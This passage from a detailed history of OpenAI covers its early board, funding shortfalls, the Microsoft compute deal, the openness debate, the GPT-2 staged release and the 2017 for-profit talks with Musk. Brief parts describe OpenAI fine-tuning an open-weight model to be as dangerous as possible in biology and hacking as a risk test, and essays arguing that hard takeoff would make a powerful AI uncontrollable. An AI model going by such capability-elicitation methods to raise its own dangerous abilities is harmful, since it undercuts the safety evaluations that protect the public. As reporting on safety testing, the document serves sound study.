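For its first year, the board consisted of the two public co-chairs and one employee, Clark, the chief operating officer. A related organization paid most of his 2016 salary. Under the bylaws, which do not mention co-chairs, the president was the chief executive and ran the board's meetings. On paper, the president was Clark, whom the launch announcement had not mentioned.

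The 2017 tax filing lists two new directors, Brockman and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy. Neither is on the registration form from that August, although Open Philanthropy had announced in March that Karnofsky would join. Musk resigned on 21 February 2018, and that year's filing no longer lists Clark as a director. It adds three people from outside the laboratory, Sue Yoon, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever's title that year was "research director", so it is unclear whether he had a seat. He had one by 2020, when OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* listed eight voting directors. The 2016 bylaws allowed only seven, so the directors had presumably amended them.

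OpenAI registered as a charity in California more than 18 months late. The state requires charities to register within 30 days of receiving assets. OpenAI first received assets on 7 January 2016, but its form did not reach the attorney general until 28 August 2017. The delay was probably an oversight. On the form, OpenAI described itself as a research organization that wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". Its certificate does not mention the safety aim.

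OpenAI applied for federal tax exemption on 1 September 2016, and the IRS granted it on 3 November, backdated to the day of incorporation. According to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the IRS in its application that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organizations and did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". This is the clearest statement from these years that OpenAI did not intend to become a business, and it is firmer than anything in the launch announcement. However, it was not a promise to the public, and a charity may change its plans.

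### How much of the $1 billion arrived

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Funding commitment announced in December 2015 | $1 billion |
| Contributions in the 2016 tax filing | $13.8 million |
| Contributions in the 2017 tax filing | $33.2 million |
| Contributions in the 2018 tax filing | $49.9 million |
| Contributions in the 2019 tax filing | $33.6 million |
| Total contributions, 2016 to 2019 | $130.5 million |
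| From Musk, according to OpenAI | Under $45 million |
| From Musk, according to reports of his lawsuit | About $38 million |
| From everyone else, according to OpenAI | Over $90 million |

In four years the donors gave about 13% of the headline figure. Gifts then nearly stopped because OpenAI was raising money from investors instead. The charity reported $3,066 in contributions for 2021.

OpenAI gave an upper limit for Musk's donations and a lower limit for everyone else's, so the two figures can't be added to get an exact total. If Musk gave $38 million, the other donors gave about $92.5 million of the total in the tax filings, which is consistent with both limits.

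Single years are harder to compare. One donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018, according to *Schedule O*, an attachment to OpenAI's 2018 filing. OpenAI counted the gift in 2018 for tax purposes and in 2017 in its financial statements. Loans also complicate the comparison because they are not contributions. The Associated Press reported that the exemption application listed a $10 million loan from Altman. But the charity's total liabilities at the end of 2016 were only $92,657, so by then either OpenAI had repaid Altman or he had turned the loan into a gift.

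It is not clear that anyone broke a promise. The funders had set no timetable, and OpenAI had said it would spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the next few years. It spent about $91 million from 2016 to 2018. Musk had privately offered to cover whatever the others did not provide, and against that offer the shortfall was about $870 million. But he had not named a date, and he kept giving for a while after leaving the board. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* that he sued as a donor who had given as recently as 2019.

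The bigger problem was that OpenAI had little in reserve and could not count on the $1 billion commitment. After subtracting its debts, it had $2.6 million at the end of 2016, $7.1 million a year later and $2.2 million at the end of 2018, which was enough for about two weeks at the rate it was then spending.

Pay made up 59% of OpenAI's expenses in 2016. Sutskever received $1.9 million that year and Goodfellow about $808,000, far above the $275,000 that Brockman had described as the founding team's salary. By 2018 pay had fallen to 26% of expenses, even though OpenAI was growing. Much of the difference probably went on computers.

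### Microsoft's cheap computers

OpenAI started looking for cheaper computing in its first year. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes draft terms from Microsoft that Altman sent Musk on 16 September 2016, two weeks after the charity applied for its tax exemption. OpenAI would get $60 million worth of computing, at list prices, over three years for $10 million. If it used less than $10 million worth, it would have to pay the difference.

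In return, OpenAI would try several Microsoft software tools and "evangelize" them to other researchers and developers. It would also promote Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, as its preferred public cloud, and Altman would announce the partnership alongside Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. This was a hosting contract, not a joint venture, so it did not contradict what OpenAI had just told the IRS. But the charity was considering a deal to help market commercial products, even though it had no plans to help develop any.

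Musk wrote that the terms made him "feel nauseous". He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computer time without a contract. Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the clause about promotion, but that OpenAI's team wanted more certainty that the computers would be available. Four days later Musk's aide Sam Teller reported that Microsoft would now do the deal for "a full $50m", apparently meaning the discount, with no promotion required, and that either side could end it at any time. Musk accepted as long as Microsoft did not use the deal in its "active messaging".

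The revised terms protected OpenAI's independence, but they also let Microsoft end the agreement, so OpenAI's researchers did not get the certainty they had asked for. The discount was also very large for a charity of this size. Valued at list prices and spread over three years, it was worth more per year than all the donations OpenAI received in 2016. Although OpenAI had no shareholders, it was already relying on Microsoft three years before the company invested in it.

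### Open Philanthropy buys a seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's main funder was Moskovitz, who in June 2015 had been one of the five people Altman wanted to govern the laboratory. The $30 million total is nearly a quarter of everything OpenAI's charity raised from 2016 to 2019, and may be only a little less than Musk gave.

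OpenAI originally asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) instead offered general funding, with a board seat for its executive director, Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

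Open Philanthropy said openly that it was paying mainly for influence. It thought AI might transform the world within 20 years, and that if it did, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing the risks. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with the launch announcement's emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because keeping some breakthroughs secure might prove important. By 2017 it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement, but it expected some might come up later.

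A grant like this is risky for a donor concerned about safety, because general funding also helps a laboratory build powerful AI sooner. Open Philanthropy planned to consider after three years whether OpenAI was doing much to reduce AI's dangers, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was at least moving it in that direction.

Karnofsky's role was the closest OpenAI came in these years to the Safety Board that Altman had proposed in 2015. But Open Philanthropy did not describe the role as having a veto, and the bylaws gave donors no right to a board seat. Karnofsky had one vote, and his colleagues could remove him without giving a reason.

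He also had close personal ties to the organization he was supposed to oversee. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. It also wrote that it had consulted its technical advisers about the grant, without specifying whether these two took part. Disclosure lets readers discount a judgment, but it does not make an overseer independent. OpenAI's first outside director was about to become the brother-in-law of one of its researchers. (The Amodeis later left and helped found Anthropic, a rival company.)

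### The mission in the tax filings

US charities describe their mission on a tax form every year. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | The announcement's goal of benefiting "humanity as a whole", plus helping the world "build safe AI technology" and openly sharing OpenAI's "plans and capabilities" |
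| 2018 and 2019 | No longer mentions openly sharing plans, or building AI as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology", where it had previously wanted to help the world build it |
| 2022 and 2023 | Adds "safely", so that OpenAI's mission is to build AI "that safely benefits humanity" |
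| 2024 | Only that OpenAI will ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" received the most attention. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that every previous filing had included the word, but only two did. Every filing before 2024 did contain the phrase "safe AI technology", however, so Gioino was right that OpenAI had removed all mention of safety. OpenAI dropped its promise to share its plans openly much earlier, in the filing for the year it published the Charter, and that change drew less attention.

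Willison argues that these statements carry legal weight because the IRS can use them to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission. That is partly true, but the certificate sets the charity's purpose. The 2024 wording matches the phrase OpenAI had put in its certificate four years earlier, so OpenAI may simply have been updating the statement to match.

When OpenAI announced its restructuring plans, it gave a general explanation for rewording its mission. In the passage Gioino quotes, it said it had adopted the newer phrase and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This explains why OpenAI preferred the newer sentence, but not why the tax form leaves out the second half, about safe AGI.

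## The promise of openness and how it narrowed

OpenAI's founders did not define the "open" in its name. It could have meant that OpenAI would publish its research, that it would release its code and trained models, that anyone could use its patents, or that everyone would share in the benefits of AI. An organization can do any of these without the others. For example, it can publish a method but withhold the finished program, or offer a free product but keep the method secret.

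| What "open" could mean | What the founding texts contain | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | The announcement: researchers "strongly encouraged" to publish | Encouragement, with no duty to publish |
| Releasing code or models | The announcement: code as one form of publication. The certificate: OpenAI will "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable" | An aim with a wide exception |
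| Sharing patents | The announcement: patents, "if any", "will be shared with the world" | A plain promise |
| Sharing the benefits | The announcement: AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" | A statement of belief |

OpenAI's firmest promise of openness was to share its patents with the world, which was also the easiest to make because it had none at the time. By 2024 it held some, and it pledged to use them only defensively. That pledge protects people who take no action against OpenAI, but it is narrower than the original promise to share the patents.

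Altman went much further when he and Musk spoke to the journalist Steven Levy for the launch. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reprints part of the interview. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman expected it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone", and added that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy wrote in his introduction that OpenAI "vows to make its results public and its patents royalty-free", a passage quoted in the blogger pbokelly's *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers* (2015).

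Altman's public promise went well beyond his private plan of June, which had left undecided how much to open-source.

### Many AIs or only a few

Musk told Levy that the choice was between a small number of AIs and many, and that "probably many is good". His first reason was that if everybody has AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest. The Kurzweil Library quotes him calling this the best defence against misuse. His second reason was that he wanted each AI to act as an extension of a person's will.

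Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Musk said the founders had debated that quite a bit. Altman answered that good people outnumber bad ones and can work together to restrain them, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought the really bad outcome would be a single AI, vastly more powerful than anything else, that went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

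This argument holds only if the AIs are roughly equal in power, their owners can control them, and defending against an AI isn't much harder than attacking with one. Altman and Musk did not defend any of these assumptions in the part of the interview that survives in the blog post.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, attacked the first two on 17 December 2015. He opened with a parable in which worried elites in 1920 try to stop any one country from monopolizing the atom bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, then post the instructions to every household. But a small mistake in assembly blows up half the planet.

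His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Making a very powerful AI do what its makers intend is difficult, and it takes long testing. Talk of who will "use" such a machine assumes that somebody has already solved this problem.
2. A developer who skips the testing will finish sooner than one who does it. The careful developer can win only with a head start, which Alexander had hoped would come from the best researchers all joining the careful side.
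3. If the careful developer publishes each discovery, the careless one can download it and switch the machine on first. The head start disappears.
4. Progress from a weak AI to one far beyond humans might be very fast, which writers on the subject call a "hard takeoff". In that case there would be no period in which many people owned comparable AIs that kept one another in check. Tests on the weak system would also reveal little about how the strong one would behave.
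5. Openness therefore pays off if progress is slow and control is easy, and it could be fatal if progress is fast and control is hard.

Alexander also thought the benefits were too small to justify the gamble. He pointed out that people had once feared Microsoft would control all of computing, but competitors overtook it, and that governments break up companies that become too powerful. This is the weakest part of his essay, because he spends only a few sentences on the possibility of a company secretly becoming more powerful than the government. His main response is that rule by Google would be better than extinction, which is true, but someone could reasonably want to avoid both. He did accept that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if AI improved slowly.

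He ended up guessing that the founders were acting out of desperation, because careless competitors were moving so fast. He hoped they had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". (Altman had proposed one to Musk four weeks earlier, but it never got into the bylaws.)

Bill Hibbard, who was petitioning for transparency in AI, replied to Alexander in March 2016. His *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) brought up the scale of computing resources that the first human-level AI would need. If very few organizations can afford the computers, a lone fanatic who downloads the plans can't do much with them. But this offers no protection against a careless company or government, and Hibbard himself wanted to prevent large secret projects.

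Bostrom, whose book had inspired much of this worry, distinguished between kinds of openness in a 2016 paper. In a passage that O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) quotes, he judged that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good. But he thought openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrived, and leave the winner no time for safety. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about how open the field should be.

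### What the founders told each other and what they told the public

On 2 January 2016 someone sent Alexander's essay to Musk. The sender's name is blacked out in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The sender had seen Musk and Altman give many interviews "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI" and warned that open sourcing might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman.

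Sutskever replied within the hour, agreeing that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed five minutes later, replying "Yup".

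So Sutskever largely accepted Alexander's argument but concluded that it did not apply yet. That was defensible in 2016, when no laboratory had anything close to a dangerous general AI. But it depended on OpenAI recognizing when to stop publishing, and he did not suggest how it would do so.

Eleven weeks later, a fact checker at WIRED asked Brockman whether it was accurate that OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In a proposed answer he sent to Musk, Brockman wrote that OpenAI believed this was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would always give away all the benefits. Asked whether spreading the most sophisticated AI as widely as possible was humanity's best protection, he called the idea promising but wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Musk thought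 this sounded good.

According to the opening of WIRED's April article, *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, OpenAI offered researchers the chance to "eventually share most---if not all---of this research with anyone who wants it". The hedged wording probably came partly from Brockman's answers, but most readers will have remembered the next sentence, which was about giving away the century's most transformative technology.

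OpenAI publicly acknowledged that it might withhold dangerous work. Brockman was willing to tell a national magazine so in March 2016, and by about 2017 OpenAI's website mentioned future procedures for keeping technologies private. But Sutskever privately expected OpenAI to become less open, while Brockman publicly described this as a possibility. Brockman also said the early openness was best for the world, whereas Sutskever had privately explained it as a way to hire people. Researchers deciding whether to take a pay cut to join an open laboratory would have wanted to know that.

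The recruitment remark became public only in 2024, when OpenAI released the email in a post responding to Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI quoted the email as proof that Musk understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". In the post's main text, the quotation stops just before the bracketed remark about recruitment. The email supports OpenAI's point about Musk, but it is much weaker evidence of what everyone else understood, because nobody else had read it.

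### GPT-2 and the staged release

In its first years OpenAI shared much of its work freely. In April 2016 it released Gym, a free set of practice tasks for programs that learn by trial and error (Brueck, 2016, *Elon Musk Opens Up a Free Training Gym for Artificial Intelligence*, Fortune). By April 2018, when its strategy director Jack Clark testified to a congressional subcommittee, it had also released new algorithms with their code and tools that other researchers used. But OpenAI had just helped write a report on malicious uses of AI, and Clark also asked for new norms so that developers would "think twice before releasing" something that others could easily misuse (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*).

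OpenAI acted on that advice on 14 February 2019, when it presented GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 was a program trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening with paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. On subjects that were common in its training text, about half of its samples were reasonable. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

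OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI quoted a sentence from its 2018 Charter about expecting to publish less. It called the decision an experiment and said it might turn out to be wrong. It also admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to discuss it.

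At this point OpenAI had promised only to discuss the matter again in six months. In May it announced a "staged release", which MIT Technology Review described that August as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. By November, when it released the last version, OpenAI was calling the staged release its "original" plan.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
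| 14 February | 124 million parameters (first given as 117 million) | 8% |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Most academics who worked on language disliked the February decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract press coverage. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. Mark Riedl pointed out in a tweet that Packt collected that withholding the model made it look more impressive while preventing anyone from checking the results.

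Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, had a more practical objection. She told a panel that a determined attacker could rebuild GPT-2 from the published paper, so OpenAI would really be shutting out students and academics with few resources. Two OpenAI researchers on the panel, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, replied that they weren't confident people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones.

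Hugh Zhang, an editor at the AI magazine The Gradient, made the most developed case for release in its *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that public awareness gives no protection against destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but removes most of the power of deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He thought this was why Photoshop had done little harm. He therefore wanted OpenAI to make GPT-2 as widely known as possible, or at least to commit to a release date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's comparison also doesn't work very well for spam, which does damage through volume even when nobody believes most of it.

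Outsiders soon tested the claim that GPT-2 was easy to copy. By 20 August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. None had released a full-sized version, and some had adopted staged release. But within days, two students at Brown University put their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy online. In *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate.

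OpenAI and its partners studied the risks in the meantime. It collected the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) and in its August and November posts:

- **Persuasion:** In one group of readers that researchers at Cornell surveyed, 72% found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones from The New York Times. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. In a later survey the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the half-sized one 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.
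- **Propaganda:** Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and got synthetic propaganda for each.
- **Detection:** OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. It had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.
- **Actual misuse:** OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

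The last finding doesn't settle who was right in February, because a lack of misuse could mean either that the delay worked or that there was never much danger. The Brown students' copy is better evidence for the critics, since a comparable model had been online for over two months when OpenAI reported no misuse. But two months is a short time, and few people outside the field had heard of either model.

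GPT-2 is a poor example of OpenAI abandoning openness, because anyone could download the full model nine months after it was announced, although OpenAI published only part of the training data. Other developers also learned from OpenAI's decision to release the model in stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists staged release among the standard ways to release a model and describes how it can fail. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model itself, but someone leaked the model 12 days after the service opened.

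### Secrecy inside OpenAI and the sale of GPT-3

In February 2020, MIT Technology Review published a long report on OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao, who had spent three days at its office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators and others. Many of the people she interviewed insisted on anonymity, some because they feared retaliation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reported that she found "a misalignment" between what OpenAI said in public and how it worked in private. The forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review feature on OpenAI?* quotes her as blaming "fierce competitiveness and mounting pressure for ever more funding" for eroding OpenAI's founding ideals of transparency and collaboration.

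Readers cannot check anonymous accounts, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk. But three dozen interviews is a lot for an organization of OpenAI's size at the time. She also found that employees were afraid to talk about how OpenAI was run, a problem that the debate over GPT-2 had mostly missed. Worries about misuse can justify keeping a model private, but they don't explain that fear.

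A few months later OpenAI stopped giving away its best language models. In May 2020 it published a detailed paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In June it began offering access through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send text to the model and get text back while the model stays on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI said it chose this arrangement because the income would help pay for its research, the model was too large for most people to run, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it.

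The third reason is a good one, because nobody can take back a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. That was the central problem with GPT-2. The first reason was new. In 2015 OpenAI had said it could share its work because it didn't need to make money, but now it did need money and was selling its work to get it.

In September 2020 Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced that it had an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other customers could still use the API, but only Microsoft could build the underlying model into its own products. It is difficult to see this as a safety measure, since a second company now had the model. Musk, who had left the board by then, tweeted that it seemed like "the opposite of open". (Anandkumar had used the same words about GPT-2.)

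### GPT-4 and the return to open weights

OpenAI had kept the GPT-3 model to itself but published how it worked. In March 2023 it withheld that information for GPT-4 too, leaving the model's size, training data and training method out of its technical report and citing both competition and safety. Fortune (2023) reported Sutskever as saying that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". He had predicted something close to this in 2016, but without mentioning competitors.

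Some critics made a safety argument of their own. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, quoted on downes.ca, said that without knowing the training data, users could not tell where GPT-4 was likely to fail. William Falcon, who created the programming tool PyTorch Lightning, accepted that a company had every right to keep such things secret but thought doing so set a "bad precedent". Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who "actually wants to work on Open AI", and linked his Twitter profile to actuallyopenai.com.

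On 1 October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board by email that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, and to do it before Stability did. He wrote that this discourages others from releasing similar models and "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) posted it in July. Altman proposed using openness to keep competitors weak, which is nearly the reverse of the 2015 argument for having many AIs. OpenAI did not release such a model at the time.

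By 2025, competitors including the Chinese company DeepSeek were giving away very capable models, and Altman said at that year's TED conference that OpenAI would release one too. Search Engine Journal noted that he did not say whether DeepSeek had forced the decision. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Their licence allows anyone to use, modify and sell them. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the retrained version stayed below the company's own threshold for high risk.

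OpenAI kept the training data for both models private. That October it added gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort text according to a safety policy the user writes. In December 2026 its most capable models were still available only through its own services and those of its commercial partners.

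## The failed for-profit talks of 2017 and Musk's departure

Musk had doubts about the charity within a year of its launch. In December 2016 he emailed colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". He thought the nonprofit structure had reduced the sense of urgency. The email, which Field lists among the trial exhibits, came about six months before Sutskever began sending him estimates of how much computing OpenAI would need.

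### What the founders thought AGI would cost

The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains much of the founders' correspondence from 2017, including an update Sutskever sent Musk on 12 June. He wrote that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Until recently, a large cluster had only let a laboratory run more experiments at once, so universities could keep up with Google. Researchers had now learned to spread one experiment across hundreds of graphics chips (GPUs), so the smallest competitive cluster was 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI, he said, needed ten times as many GPUs within two months.

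A month later he said that OpenAI had 600 GPUs and wanted 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000, and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI's new chips would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. After that, hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, although he thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

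Donors could probably have paid for the next year, since they gave OpenAI $33.2 million in 2017. They were very unlikely to give $10 billion, and Sutskever thought OpenAI might need it soon. He wrote that in as little as four years there could be enough computing for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. (He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which was far too optimistic.)

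In its first post about Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that the founders realized in early 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". The 2017 emails in the archive support a need for billions in total, but not per year. The annual figure appears in an email Musk sent in December 2018. In November 2017, Brockman put the upper limit for the following year at $150 million and noted that more money wouldn't make OpenAI move faster at that point.

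Sutskever also wanted "an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a startup the founders discussed merging with. A charity has no shares to offer a startup's owners, which may be why this led to a conversation about OpenAI's legal form. On 13 July Brockman described that conversation to Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was his go-between with OpenAI. Musk had told Brockman that a nonprofit was definitely the right form early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

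Eight days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a timetable: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a research and hardware for-profit from 2018, and eventually a government project. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step.

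### Shares and board seats

The founders negotiated for about six weeks. On 28 August Zilis sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They could accept Musk having nearly full control if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, and wanted a guarantee that power would be shared out after two or three years. They also hoped to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start. Musk answered seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company."

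Brockman's first instinct was to give the founders equal shares. By September he and Sutskever were proposing to give Musk more than four times as much as any other founder. The terms in the table come from the emails and Field's summaries of the exhibits.

| Term | Musk's position | Brockman and Sutskever's position |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 50% to 60% for himself, according to a text message between Brockman and Zilis | 51.20% for Musk and 11.01% each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever |
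| Board seats | Four for Musk to fill, three for the other founders | Three for Musk, three for the other founders |
| Duration of Musk's control | At first, though it would "change quickly" | A guaranteed end after two or three years |

Musk explained his plan for the board in an email on 13 September. OpenAI's timeline quotes him as wanting to "unequivocally have initial control of the company". It omits the end of the sentence, "but this will change quickly", though it prints the full email underneath. Musk expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, and at 16 he would have a quarter of the votes. He wrote that if everyone else they had asked to join was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

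But he also proposed that each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. On a first board of seven, any two directors could therefore have blocked a new one. Musk would have appointed four of the seven, so his appointees could have preserved his majority for as long as they wanted.

On 15 September, Musk had his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, register a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The founders called this kind of company a "B-corp". Musk had texted Zilis that they should get going on "the OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya".

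OpenAI says that Musk also demanded to be chief executive and told the others he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Altman testified that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract limiting it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that the co-founders asked what would happen to that control when he died, and Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children. These accounts come from Musk's opponents in court, but they are consistent with his emails about the board.

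Brockman was also thinking about money. In private notes that September, he asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He worried that Musk's terms would ruin "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Local News Matters reported that he said at the trial that a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile.

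### The email of 20 September 2017

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting Musk's terms. On 20 September they emailed him and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They were willing to give up shares and make themselves easy to fire, but they had realized the day before that they had been careless about who would control AGI.

Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want that control. But he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They rejected his argument that their power to leave would restrain him, because they thought the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and they shared Musk's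 fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. They therefore objected to building a company where Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to".

This was the founders' 2015 argument against Google, applied to OpenAI's largest donor.

They had different concerns about Altman. They wrote that they couldn't fully trust his judgment because they didn't understand his "cost function", meaning what he was really trying to achieve. He also wanted to be chief executive, and his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" They also praised him for standing his ground on long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore the problem. They admitted they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years drive their decisions.

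Musk replied nine minutes later that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but that he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Within the hour he added that he wasn't asking them to accept his earlier terms, which were no longer on offer. He had already stopped some of the money. According to Field, Birchall told Musk in late August that he was holding back the usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk told him to continue.

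Altman wrote the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to keep the nonprofit, and knew they would have to guarantee they wouldn't leave to do something else. Altman told her he had lost a lot of trust in the two of them and found their messages "childish at times". He also said Karnofsky, the director from Open Philanthropy, was "irked" by the move towards a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI remained a charity, perhaps $100 million.

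It isn't clear that this was a promise. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that in early October Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to terms. He would get two more board seats, and they would agree not to quit for some time and sign a non-solicit agreement, which normally bars people from recruiting their colleagues. They never accepted. (That same month Musk told a co-founder of Neuralink that he had no problem with Neuralink recruiting OpenAI's staff.) So Brockman and Sutskever had said what they would like to do and discussed a guarantee, but the published documents don't show that they gave one. Altman's message was warmer, and Musk could reasonably have taken it as a commitment.

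### Brockman's notes from November

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes during the lawsuit. On 6 November 2017, Brockman recorded a discussion in which Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy with the nonprofit. Altman said that if the other two wouldn't be happy with the nonprofit, they should work out the B-corp. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp."

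Other lines from that day became central to Musk's case:

- He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie".
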